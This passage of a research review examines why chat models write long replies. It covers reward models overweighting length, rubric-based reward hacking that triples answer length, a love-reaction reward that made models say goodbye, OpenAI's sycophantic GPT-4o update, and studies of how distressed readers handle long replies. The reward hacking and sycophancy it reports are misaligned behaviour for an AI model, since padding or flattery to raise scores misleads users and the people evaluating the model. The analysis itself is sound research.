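Length alone doesn't explain the improvement. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while answers from PPO with the length-only score averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model learned to be more descriptive instead. When they removed the penalty, the length-only win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD, even though the answers were longer.

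The preference for length in the original data was small. Raters chose the longer answer in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. Yet when each dataset's reward model scored sets of eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD.

The reward models had already exaggerated raters' preference for longer answers before optimisation began. Singhal and colleagues found that these models learned little from most pairs, and mostly favoured the longer answer when they were confident. Almost all of their confident mistakes were on pairs where raters had chosen the shorter answer. This may also help explain why, in the previous section, raters' choices alone didn't seem to account for the reward models' bias towards length. If quality is hard to learn and length is easy, a reward model can come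 to rely on length more than the raters did.

Tripling the weight of the KL penalty during PPO limited the effect, reducing the mean WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 120, but the resulting model won only 45% of comparisons with one trained with ordinary PPO. Balancing the preference data by length worked well on Stack, where the model's answers became shorter than before PPO and won 57% of comparisons with those from ordinary PPO. It failed on WebGPT, where the balanced reward model was barely more accurate than chance.

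These models were small by 2026 standards, and they were trained with reward models that often ranked answers differently from the raters. WebGPT's reward model matched the raters' preference only 61.5% of the time.

### Longer answers under rubrics

Some developers now replace the overall preference score with a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. Another language model, called the verifier, checks which criteria an answer meets. If $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $c_k$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

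$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Answers can grow much longer during training even when they are scored against a rubric, which seems harder to satisfy with padding than a rater's general impression. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions, and its average answer nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 characters to 5,778. (Reward hacking means raising the score without improving what the score is supposed to measure.)

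In the rubrics for 500 of the prompts, criteria that credit an answer for containing something, such as three symptoms of a disease or advice to see a doctor, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require an answer to avoid a fault, such as a false statement, carried 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. The share rose most for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

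The covariance theorem suggests how optimisation could lengthen answers even if no criterion mentions length. An extra paragraph may satisfy another criterion and will rarely make the answer fail one it already meets. Longer answers would then tend to score higher, so optimisation would make them more common.

Three strong language models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then compared answers from before and after training. When they used the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, out of seven, were:

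| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

These results came from training with a verifier that agreed with the three strong models on about 92% of criteria, so the main problem was probably in the rubric. A weaker verifier, GPT-4o mini, made things worse. By the end of medical training, all three strong models rejected 65% of the criteria it had newly credited.

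The link between the rubrics' emphasis on content and the growth in length is only correlational. For the same prompt at different points in training, length correlated at 0.53 with how well an answer met the criteria for required content, and at about zero with how well it avoided faults. But Mahmoud and colleagues didn't run the obvious test of training a second model on rubrics with more weight on faults. They also trained only once in each configuration.

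Even the ratings without a rubric used instructions that named conciseness as one of the qualities to rate and told the judges to mark down long lists with several errors. Judges given these instructions didn't favour long answers, though earlier LLM judges had, so what a judge rewards may depend a good deal on what developers ask it to look for.

### Learning from users' reactions

Training on signals from users can also produce strange habits, and these don't always make replies longer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained chat models partly on a prediction of whether the user would react to a reply with "love". These models said "bye" more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users tended to give love reactions at the end of a conversation, so replies that said goodbye tended to score highly. In one conversation, the most heavily optimised model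 answered gibberish with a goodbye, and kept saying goodbye as the user wrote more. The paper suggests optimising for love reactions only while a separate helpfulness score stays high.

The best-known case is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, described earlier, for which OpenAI trained the model partly on users' clicks. OpenAI wrote in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which made replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". By then 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

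The second account, published three days later, is more detailed. Besides the clicks, the update included better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory of earlier conversations also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

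This explanation fits the theory. Suppose that training combines two rewards, $r = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2$. Under weak optimisation, the change in agreement $A$ depends on

$$\mathrm{Cov}(A, r) = w_1\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, r_1) + w_2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, r_2)$$

If the primary reward has a covariance of −1 with agreement and the click-based reward has one of +1.5, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give a combined covariance of −0.5, and the model becomes less agreeable. With equal weights, the combined covariance is +0.25 and the model becomes more agreeable. Changing the weights can therefore reverse the effect of training, even if neither reward changes. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI published neither its weights nor a measurement of sycophancy before and after the update.

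OpenAI's standard evaluations, like the small trial with users, mostly looked good before the release. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about the change in tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests required for a release measured it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI had to choose between relying on the good results and acting on the testers' concerns, and it released the update.

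The trial with users was unlikely to reveal the problem because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of signal that training had just started to reward. If people click thumbs-up on flattery, a model trained on clicks will flatter them and then do well in a test that counts clicks. The trial also measured side-by-side preferences and usage, but a flattering model may do well on those too if people enjoy being flattered.

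The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In the second account, OpenAI added that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been one of its main concerns.

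## What long, list-heavy text demands of a reader, calm or under stress

Training can make replies longer than users need. Users can skip text they don't want, so the harm from the extra text depends on how hard it is to find the useful part and how much effort the reader can manage at that moment.

### Cognitive load

People use working memory to keep the start of a sentence in mind while they read the end. Working memory holds only a few things at a time, and cognitive load is the demand that a task or text places on it. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) summarises cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller and others have developed since the 1980s.

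In this theory, load depends on the amount of information and on element interactivity, which is the number of pieces of information a reader has to consider together because each affects the others. Twenty French words for animals take a while to learn, but a learner can study them one at a time. It is harder to think about whether to resign and move in with a parent who has dementia, even if the question is described in a few sentences, because the answer depends on the parent's needs, the family's savings and how fast the illness will progress.

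Some cognitive load comes from the material itself, and a writer can't remove it without leaving something out. The rest comes from poor presentation, such as putting an urgent step under the fourth of six headings, and doesn't help the reader understand. The right presentation also depends on what the reader already knows. An explanation that helps a beginner can hinder an expert, which psychologists call the expertise reversal effect.

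The theory suggests that a list should help when the reader can deal with one item at a time. Someone restarting a router can carry out the first step, forget it and go on to the second. Someone scanning a list of pharmacies can stop at the first one that is open.

The long reply to the woman whose mother has dementia presents its thirty points as equally important, so she has to work out which ones matter that night. The layout also hides that the financial points depend on whether she resigns. Putting thirty points in order of urgency is a lot of work, and she would be doing it on the day of the diagnosis.

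A shorter reply wouldn't necessarily solve this, because a model can fit the same number of points into fewer words. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Factual Accuracy*, asked models to explain things from one perspective, such as only the economic causes of an event. When the researchers supplied documents that covered only the requested perspective, GPT-5's average reply fell from 487 tokens to 237, but the share of its explanations that fitted the request rose only from 40% to 49%. The experiment had no human readers, so it doesn't show how much the unwanted explanations would have bothered anyone.

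### Signs of difficulty in 84,000 conversations

Wang, Bilal and Zaman, of the British firm Stripe Partners, looked for signs that real users were struggling. Paid volunteers in the United States had shared their ChatGPT and Gemini histories from July to October 2025. The researchers picked out about 43,100 conversations on finance and 41,500 on health, nearly all of them with ChatGPT.

They used two signs of difficulty. The first was a repeated prompt. A program reduced each prompt to its meaningful words and compared it with every earlier prompt in the conversation. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of words in two prompts, their similarity is

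$$S = \max\left(S_{\text{text}},\; \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},\; 0.85\,\frac{|A \cap B|}{\min(|A|,|B|)}\right)$$

where $S_{\text{text}}$ compares the two prompts character by character. A score of 0.72 or more counted as a repeat. This is a rough measure. Someone who asks for the best high yield savings account and then for high yield savings account rates would count as repeating themselves, although the second question is a natural follow-up.

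The second sign was a message showing that the user hadn't understood the reply, such as "I don't get your answer". A small language model found these messages and separated them from questions about the subject.

The researchers then measured the replies that came before the first sign of difficulty. They recorded the average number of words, the ease of reading (from the length of words and sentences), the variety of vocabulary, the ratio of content words to function words, and the number of headings, list items, bold phrases and emojis per 30 words. In simplified form, their regression for repeated prompts is

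$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1 L + b_2 V + b_3 L V + \cdots$$

$p$ is the probability that the user repeats a prompt, $L$ is the average reply length and $V$ is the variety of vocabulary. The remaining terms cover the other features, the topic, the user's purpose and whether the model is ChatGPT or Gemini. An extra word changes the log-odds by $b_1 + b_3 V$, so the effect of length can depend on how varied the vocabulary is.

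The table gives odds ratios from the simpler models, which leave out terms such as $LV$. A ratio above 1 means the sign of difficulty was more common. Brackets mark results that were not statistically significant.

| | Finance: repeated prompt | Finance: reply not understood | Health: repeated prompt | Health: reply not understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a fact | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
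| Learning about a subject | 1.80 | 2.57 | (0.99) | 1.31 |
| Complex research | 2.13 | 1.28 | 1.71 | (1.22) |
| Comparing or optimising options | 1.36 | 1.81 | 1.44 | (0.90) |
| Analysing the user's own data | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.61 | 2.01 |
| One more formatting element per 30 words | 1.10 | (0.91) | 1.12 | 0.78 |

In both finance and health, the odds of a repeated prompt were about 26% lower for every 100 extra words in the reply (odds ratio 0.997 per word). This counts against the simple view that long replies confuse people.

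In the fuller models, the effect of length depended on the wording. When replies were short, a varied vocabulary went with fewer repeated prompts. This advantage shrank as replies got longer, and in finance it disappeared at around 600 words. The same pattern appeared in health. In finance, longer replies also went with fewer misunderstandings when their ratio of content words was low, but with more when it was high. The researchers warn against treating any of these crossover points as a general limit on length.

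In health conversations, users repeated their prompts more often after heavily formatted replies but complained less often that the replies were hard to understand. Perhaps lists are easy to follow but more often miss what the user wanted, though the study can't test that.

Longer replies went with less repetition, perhaps because they answered more of the question. The way the researchers measured length may also have contributed. In conversations without a repeated prompt, they averaged the length of all the replies, but in the others they used only the replies before the first repeat. If replies tend to get longer as a conversation goes on, this would make long replies look better than they are.

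The study also can't detect people who give up quietly. Compensis (2026), in *Information Overload in Information Seeking with Conversational Agents*, surveyed 50 German adults. Of the 45 whose answers to this question were properly recorded, eight said they sometimes stopped altogether when replies were overly complex or misleading. Participants rated their overload at 3.74 out of 7 on average, so most were not seriously overloaded. Those who more often found replies too detailed also reported more difficulty processing them (a correlation of 0.56). But 36% said replies were sometimes too short.

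### Experiments on length

In *Textual Cues, Cognitive Load, and Social Fatigue*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave people a faulty digital recorder and asked them to report the problem to a customer-service chatbot. They randomly assigned each person to one of four scripted bots. The scripts all led to the same outcome but differed in length and in information volume, which the researchers measured by the variety of nouns and verbs.

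| Script | Words | Information volume (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Long, high information | 2,004 | 7.3 |
| Long, low information | 1,822 | 6.8 |
| Short, high information | 1,212 | 7.1 |
| Short, low information | 493 | 6.1 |

Among the 142 people in the analysis, the long scripts raised reported cognitive load by about 1.2 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 1.6), and high information volume raised it by about 0.7. People who got the long scripts were also more inclined to stop using such chatbots, and higher load and fatigue statistically accounted for nearly all of that difference.

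This is fairly good evidence that people dislike a long exchange when a shorter one would get the same result. The scale may not have measured only working memory, since two of its four items were about whether the replies were unclear or ineffective. Still, Wu and colleagues got similar results when they used eye-tracking data instead. They varied the length of a whole dialogue, so the experiment doesn't show how long a single reply should be.

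Length might also affect whether readers notice mistakes. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, gave 24 professionals 15 reasoning problems, each with an explanation and a conclusion from GPT-5. In seven of them, the researchers had replaced the conclusion with a wrong one and left the reasoning intact. Participants judged whether each answer was correct.

| GPT-5's answer | Short explanation | Medium | Long |
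|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 72% judged it rightly | 81% | 80% |
| Wrong | 25% (13–42) | 54% (36–71) | 31% (17–49) |

The brackets show 95% confidence intervals. Guessing would give 50%, so people did worse than chance when the answer was wrong and came with a short or long explanation. They tended to accept a conclusion that contradicted the reasoning above it.

The apparent advantage of medium length is much less certain. Friedman and colleagues sorted GPT-5's explanations into thirds by length, rather than writing each explanation at three lengths. Each group had only two or three wrong answers on average, so one unusually easy problem could account for much of the difference. The explanations also ran from 42 to 150 words, so even the "long" ones were shorter than many ordinary chat replies.

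Friedman and colleagues expected medium length to work best partly because of an experiment by Xinyue Chen and others on taking notes with AI. Participants preferred more help because it took less effort, but they did better on a test after an intermediate amount. If that applies to chat replies too, readers won't reliably prefer the reply they learn most from.

### Reading in a crisis

Neither Wu and colleagues nor Friedman and colleagues tested anyone under serious stress. Their participants were calm, or at worst annoyed about a broken recorder. Acute stress reduces working memory, as Fonseca and colleagues point out, so a reply that someone could normally manage might be too much for them under stress. If the reduction is small, though, a long reply may only be tiring.

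Interviews with people who have been through a crisis suggest that distress can greatly reduce how much a reader takes in. Cohen, Rifkin‐Zybutz and colleagues (2022), in *Web‐based support services to help prevent suicide in young people and students*, interviewed nine people aged 16 to 25 and four GPs about crisis websites. Both groups said that large amounts of information were overwhelming and would put a young person off. One GP said that people at their lowest "can barely process information". One young person praised clear headings for making text easy to skim, but said that some people in a crisis "might not even read" a list of bullet points.

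For *Online help for people with suicidal thoughts* (2020), Biddle, Derges and colleagues interviewed 53 adults who had used the internet in connection with such thoughts. Many valued detailed websites for learning about a diagnosis or treatment. In a crisis, however, they found that information was not enough, and one didn't want to read "paragraphs and paragraphs". They also found the sites impersonal and disliked being sent to services they had already tried, so a shorter page with the same advice would probably not have helped them much.

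They wanted an immediate response from someone, ideally in writing. Some of the young people Cohen and colleagues interviewed also found texting easier than a phone call when they were anxious. A chat model has an advantage over a static page because it can respond immediately and in writing, but it loses some of that advantage if its response reads like the page.

A short list can still help. Siry, Knoepke and colleagues (2021), in *Lethal Means Counseling for Suicidal Adults in the Emergency Department*, asked 27 adults about a guide to storing guns and medicines safely during a suicidal crisis. All had experience of suicidal thoughts or attempts, either their own or a relative's. One said that people in a crisis wouldn't know what to do if asked to come up with a safety plan, but could pick from a list of good options. Another preferred three simple suggestions to the pros and cons of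 each option, which they thought would be more useful to the family.

This fits cognitive load theory well. If every option is acceptable, the reader can choose one without comparing it with the rest. One person Biddle and colleagues interviewed found a step-by-step crisis plan useful and wished such plans were easier to find.

It also complicates the case for answering distress with a question. An open question can be hard work too, particularly if answering it means making a plan. To answer the question in the short reply, the woman whose mother has dementia only has to recount what the doctors told her. That is probably easier than making a plan, but none of these studies tested it.

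Someone who needs brief information while acutely ill may find a longer explanation useful a few weeks later. For *Demands on Health Information and Clinical Practice Guidelines for Patients* (2022), Schladitz, Weitzel and colleagues interviewed 15 people in Germany who had a mental illness, a relative with one, or both. One recalled that the first few information sessions in hospital "just went completely past me". Some participants wanted only the most necessary information during an acute phase, and more detail once the person was stable. Most suggested that an ideal guide for patients would be 20 to 50 pages long, with a leaflet of one to four pages to introduce it.

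These four studies agree closely on the main point, but they cover only 108 people, who volunteered and mostly described past crises. Siry and colleagues note that calm people tend to misjudge how they think and choose in a heated state, and this applies to their own participants, none of whom was suicidal when interviewed. The interviewees also discussed websites and printed guides, not chat models, so the studies don't show how much of a chat model's reply a person in crisis would take in.

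### Readers with lasting difficulties

Some people have trouble with long text even when they aren't in a crisis. Participants in the German interviews said that mental illness and some medicines can reduce concentration. They recommended headings, lists, short paragraphs, diagrams and plain wording, so they didn't object to formatting in general. Schladitz and colleagues also cite a survey in which 58.8% of people in Germany had low health literacy, meaning trouble finding, understanding, judging or using health information. Other research they cite found lower health literacy among people with mental illnesses.

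The chatbot experiments provide little evidence about readers with depression, ADHD, cognitive impairment or low literacy. Everyone in Wu and colleagues' analysis was at university or had a degree, and Friedman and colleagues recruited professionals, most of whom regularly did analytical work. Neither team compared people with and without these conditions, or looked at people with low literacy. If long replies are harder for these groups, the average effects may understate the problem.

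In the large study of conversations, the odds that a user failed to understand a reply were 1.86 times as high in health conversations that mentioned a mental, behavioural or neurodevelopmental condition as in those that mentioned no disease. The odds of a repeated prompt were 1.39 times as high. These figures only hint at how people with such conditions cope with replies, because the researchers identified conditions by matching words in the conversation, and the user could have been a parent, a student or a nurse. The category also combines depression and anxiety with psychosis, addiction and conditions such as ADHD, and these may affect reading in very different ways.

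Simpler wording may not be enough either. In the finance conversations, replies that scored as easier to read were associated with more misunderstanding, especially when the user's own prompts were hard to read. Wang and colleagues caution that a hard-to-read prompt doesn't mean its writer reads poorly, since it may just contain technical terms. Their readability score counts only syllables, words and sentences, so a reply can score well even if the reader has to weigh a dozen conditions at once.

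For people who struggle to read, text itself may be the problem. Cohen and colleagues recommend expanding text-based crisis services because young people preferred them, but add that providers should keep users with low literacy in mind.

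## How chat models answer people in distress

Researchers mostly test chat models on simulated users, because putting real people into a crisis would be unethical. One language model plays someone in distress, another answers, and a third often grades the conversation. In these tests the answers are usually long and sympathetic, and they tend to give advice before the simulated user has explained much about the situation. But when real people compare single answers, they often like the models' answers at least as much as professionals'.

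### How long the replies are

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how safely chat models respond to people who may be suicidal. The test comes mainly from Spring Health, a mental health company, and uses 100 invented users, 90 of them with some suicide risk. A language model plays each user and is told to write as that person would and to end the conversation if the chat model seems to have nothing more to offer. Many simulated users did leave, apparently out of frustration.

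| Chat model | Mean length of reply | Median | A quarter of replies were at least this long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 457 | 392 | 588 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 400 | 355 | 538 |
| GPT-5.2 | 338 | 321 | 455 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 331 | 329 | 434 |
| Grok 4 | 324 | 280 | 452 |
| GPT-4o | 240 | 249 | 312 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 205 | 230 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 175 | 187 | 218 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 163 | 163 | 236 |
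| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 151 | 148 | 222 |

Belli and colleagues don't give a unit for reply length, but it is very probably words. Multiplying the mean length by the number of replies gives 0.36 million for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.10 million for Grok 3. If those are words, at about four tokens to every three words, they come to 0.48 and 1.46 million tokens, close to the 0.5 to 1.5 million output tokens reported for a typical run.

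The simulated users averaged about 60 words per message, and the chat models wrote between 2.6 and 6.9 times as much. Newer models weren't consistently wordier. Grok 4 wrote less than Grok 3, while GPT-5.2 wrote more than GPT-4o. Three of the four Claude models never wrote replies much longer than 300 words, possibly because a limit in the test's settings cut some off, so the Claude figures may be too low.

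Clinicians helped write the test's rubric, which rates giving crisis resources in a hard-to-digest way as suboptimal but unlikely to do much harm, and failing to give them as potentially very harmful. That ordering seems right, because a suicidal person who has to hunt through a reply for a phone number is still better off than one whose reply doesn't include it.

Therapists write much less than chatbots when they answer by text. Scholich, Barr and colleagues, in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, asked 17 licensed therapists to type replies to two invented clients. One was caught between a girlfriend and family, and the other described depression and social anxiety, then suicidal thoughts. In May 2024, the researchers sent the same messages to seven chatbots, including ChatGPT and companion apps such as Replika. The therapists wrote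 an average of 392.5 words in total and the chatbots 1,414.9. Each client sent five or six messages, so the therapists wrote roughly 35 words per reply and the chatbots 130. The therapists were filling in a survey form, which may have made them briefer than they would be with a client, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

### Sympathy, then a plan

How the models use the extra words matters too. Fonseca and colleagues had GPT-4.1 play seven caregivers, most with different personalities and ways of coping. Each caregiver had learned that day that a close relative had dementia, and had no family or friends to lean on. Each talked to four chat models, and GPT-5.4 graded the 28 conversations.

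| | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Medium | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean words per reply | 313 | 354 | 587 | 276 |
| Model's words for each word from the caregiver | 1.8 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Premature problem-solving, per conversation | 1.0 | 0.7 | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| Crisis skills (out of 36) | 22.9 | 31.1 | 19.6 | 28.3 |
| Fall in the caregiver's negative emotion (on a scale of 1 to 5) | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

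Premature problem-solving means offering solutions, advice or a plan before exploring the person's situation. The conversations averaged about five model replies, so Mistral Medium did this in most of its replies and the other models did it about once per conversation. The researchers counted any reply over 160 words as long, and 89% of all replies were longer than that.

GPT-5.4 found no case in which a model ignored an emotional disclosure. The usual fault was closer to that of the long reply in the constructed example, which opens with sympathy and then gives a plan. Mistral Medium's sympathy was also often generic. Nearly three times per conversation, it said it understood the caregiver's feelings without showing that it did. The grading recorded no questions from it in five of its seven conversations, but each reply got only one label, so questions inside long replies may have been missed.

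In these results, a model's wordiness didn't reliably predict its crisis skills. Mistral Medium was the wordiest model and had the lowest score, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote more than GPT-4.1 and scored eight points higher. Caregivers' negative emotion fell with all four models, including the wordiest, and the differences between models could easily be chance.

That last result offers little reassurance, because a language model simulated the caregivers and nobody in the experiment was distressed. GPT-5.4 estimated each caregiver's emotions from the wording of the first two and last two messages. Fonseca and colleagues point out that a simulated caregiver may sound calmer at the end just because it has picked up the calm wording of the replies. A language model playing an upset person also doesn't have an upset person's reduced working memory. It can process 587 words as easily as 50, so the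 experiment doesn't test the main reason to worry about long replies in a crisis.

Judging by the ratios in the table, the simulated caregivers wrote about 150 to 190 words per message, around three times as much as the simulated users in VERA-MH. Someone in shock might type only a line or two, and the imbalance would be much larger if the models' replies stayed the same length.

The study has other limits. Each caregiver talked to each model only once, and the grader came from the same developer as one of the models. The researchers used the models through a programming interface with minimal instructions, so the consumer apps may behave differently. All four models date from 2025. The study is good evidence that these models wrote a lot and often gave advice early, but it can't show how that affects caregivers.

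Scholich and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared chatbots with therapists. Two researchers labelled each message using a standard list of therapeutic techniques.

| Average number over both scripts | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the client to say more about something specific | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Making a suggestion | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Teaching about psychology or therapy | 2.4 | 3.7 |
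| Affirming something the client did or said | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Reassuring | 0.2 | 1.6 |

The chatbots gave more advice than the therapists because their replies were longer, but length doesn't explain why they asked fewer questions. Per 1,000 words, the chatbots made about five suggestions and the therapists about eight. But the chatbots asked the client to say more only 2.4 times per 1,000 words, compared with 17 times for the therapists. Cutting a chatbot's reply to the length of a therapist's would therefore remove a lot of advice without making the chatbot ask more questions.

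The therapists then read conversations from three of the chatbots without knowing which was which. They praised the chatbots for validating the client and reflecting the client's feelings, but most wanted more open questions. One compared the directive advice to what a trainee would give. Another said ChatGPT's generic suggestions about relaxing and eating properly felt dismissive. A third said the emergency number should come at the very start of a reply to a suicidal client, because a person under high stress is "not gonna be reading all of this text".

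The therapists didn't always prefer shorter replies. For the suicidal client, they ranked ChatGPT above Pi and Replika, two companion apps with a more conversational style. They considered lines such as Pi's "please don't do that" unhelpful in a crisis. Pi ranked first for the client with the family conflict, and one therapist found its shorter replies easier to digest, but that ranking could be due to chance. Only three of the seven chatbots gave the suicidal client a specific number to call, so for several chatbots, missing information was a more serious problem than length.

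### Replies that let someone go on

Counsellors sometimes say only "I see" or "that sounds difficult". Such a reply, called a minimal response, shows that they are listening and leaves the other person free to continue. In *When Less Is More*, Qi (2026) looked for minimal responses in seven collections of counselling conversations in English, Chinese and Japanese.

A program first selected very short counsellor turns (up to ten words in English) that were followed by a longer client turn. It dropped questions, advice, greetings and thanks. A small language model then used the context to classify the remaining turns as minimal responses or not. Qi checked samples by hand and agreed with more than 94% of the classifications in every category.

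In the four collections written by language models, only 74 of about 911,000 counsellor turns were minimal responses, such as "I see". In the three collections with human counsellors, about 15,900 of 333,000 turns were minimal responses, or nearly 5%. The share was 21% in transcripts of face-to-face sessions but only 4% to 5% in the two collections of text counselling. A chat model that never gives minimal responses lacks a useful skill, but most of its replies should still contain more than that.

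Qi then took nearly 900 points in real or role-played sessions where a human counsellor had given a minimal response, and asked models to write the counsellor's next reply. In a second condition, Qi also told the models to favour a minimal response while the client was still describing feelings or experiences. Two LLM judges scored each reply for quality, out of 2.25, and for how likely it was to interrupt the client, from 0 to 5.

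| | Minimal responses | Quality | Risk of interrupting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chinese** | | | |
| GPT-5.4, no instruction | 0% | 2.23 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.4, told to favour minimal responses | 97% | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Human counsellors | 100% | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| **Japanese** | | | |
| GPT-5.4, no instruction | 0% | 2.12 | 2.81 |
| GPT-5.4, told to favour minimal responses | 82% | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Human counsellors | 100% | 0.52 | 0.01 |

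GPT-5.4 can write a minimal response, but it never did so without an instruction. It is less clear whether, with the instruction, it would still give a proper answer when one was needed. Qi tested the instruction only on messages that suited a minimal response, so a model that replied "I see" to everything would have scored 100%.

The judges' scores are a bigger concern. The judges gave GPT-5.4's long Chinese replies almost the maximum for quality, even though they rated the same replies as likely to interrupt the client. They gave the human counsellors about a fifth of the maximum. Qi took the quality instructions from earlier research, and they reward comprehensiveness, which a minimal response such as "I see" lacks. If a developer used scores like these as a training reward, minimal responses would become even rarer.

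The experiment also adds to the evidence that models learn length from examples. Without an instruction, a Japanese version of Llama 3.1 gave minimal responses in 3% of the test cases. After training on role-played sessions with trained counsellors, the same model gave them in 83%, although minimal responses made up only about 5% of the counsellor turns in that collection. Qi had removed the test conversations from the training data. A model trained on a Chinese collection with human counsellors gave minimal responses in only 13% of cases, compared with 0% and 0.35% for two Chinese models trained on synthetic conversations.

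No client or counselling expert rated the replies, so the study doesn't show that distressed people would welcome a minimal response from a chat model. A listener can murmur "uh-huh" while the other person is still talking, but a chat model usually answers only after the user has sent a message, and a bare "I see" might then look as if the model had nothing to offer. Qi also warns that repeating "Hmm" could feel mechanical or irritating.

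Asking a question in every reply isn't a good substitute. In one of the synthetic Chinese collections, 67% of counsellor turns ended with a question mark. Qi cites a review that found frequent questions may be associated with lower perceived empathy and helpfulness. These synthetic counsellors may ask too many questions, unlike Scholich and colleagues' chatbots, which asked too few. The short reply to the woman whose mother has dementia ends with a question, which seems fine for a first reply but would become tiring if every later reply did too.

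### When people prefer the model's answer

In blind comparisons, readers often rate chat models' long, advice-heavy answers to people with emotional problems higher than answers from professionals. One would not expect this if such answers were plainly bad for the people who receive them.

Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, took 90 questions about depression, anxiety, relationships and similar problems from a public forum where licensed therapists answer them. They paired a therapist's answer to each question with one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. The models' answers were usually longer. The reported effect sizes imply that a randomly chosen ChatGPT answer would be longer than a randomly chosen therapist's answer about 98% of the time, and a Gemini answer about 83% of the time.

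The researchers showed the answers to 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists without saying who or what had written them. The public rated the models' answers as clearer, more supportive and more respectful, and liked them better overall. The therapists tended to agree and also rated the models' answers higher for professional acceptability, but many of their results were not statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. The answers written by therapists scored as easier to read on a standard formula, so readers evidently judged clarity by more than short words and sentences.

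Gemini's answers were closest in length to the therapists', and participants who had never had therapy rated them lower than ChatGPT's. That fits a preference for longer answers, but the models differed in other ways and the analysis of ratings didn't include length, so the ratings don't show that readers liked the answers because they were long.

People could like a model's answer without wanting its help. About 76% of the public said they would rather ask a human therapist a mental health question, though more than 40% said they were likely to ask a language model one. About a quarter of the therapists would recommend a model for general information, but only 4% were at least somewhat likely to recommend one for the kind of advice given in therapy. Wang and colleagues caution that what therapists post on a public forum may be very different from what they would say to a patient.

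Young people in Norway preferred a model's answers too. *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* (Skjuve, Følstad and Brandtzaeg, 2026) used 36 questions that teenagers had sent to ung.no, a government website where professionals answer young people anonymously. GPT-4 wrote a second answer to each question in May 2023. That autumn, 123 school students aged 16 to 20 and 31 professionals who worked for the site each rated the answers to two of the questions, again without being told their source. A few of the human answers mentioned the site by name, which may have revealed the source of some.

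The students rated GPT-4's answers as significantly more relevant and useful than the professionals' answers. About 52% recommended GPT-4's answer to at least one of the two questions and a professional's answer to neither, while 19% did the reverse. Among the professionals, 42% favoured GPT-4 and 35% favoured their colleagues, and their ratings of the two did not differ significantly.

The participants also explained their choices. The table shows how many made each comment about GPT-4's answers only or about the professionals' answers only.

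| Comment | Students, on GPT-4 | Students, on professionals | Professionals, on GPT-4 | Professionals, on professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete, actionable advice | 43% | 5% | 26% | 10% |
| Easy to understand and process | 25% | 9% | 29% | 23% |
| Too detailed or hard to process | 1% | 8% | 16% | 21% |
| Too much advice | 0% | 0% | 10% | 3% |
| Too factual | 9% | 4% | 23% | 6% |

Skjuve and colleagues report that the professionals often found GPT-4's answers too detailed, but the professionals made this complaint slightly more often about answers written by fellow professionals. The complaints more distinctive of GPT-4 were about its factual tone and the amount of advice it gave. The students hardly ever found GPT-4's answers too detailed, although one complained that an answer was far too long and never got to the point.

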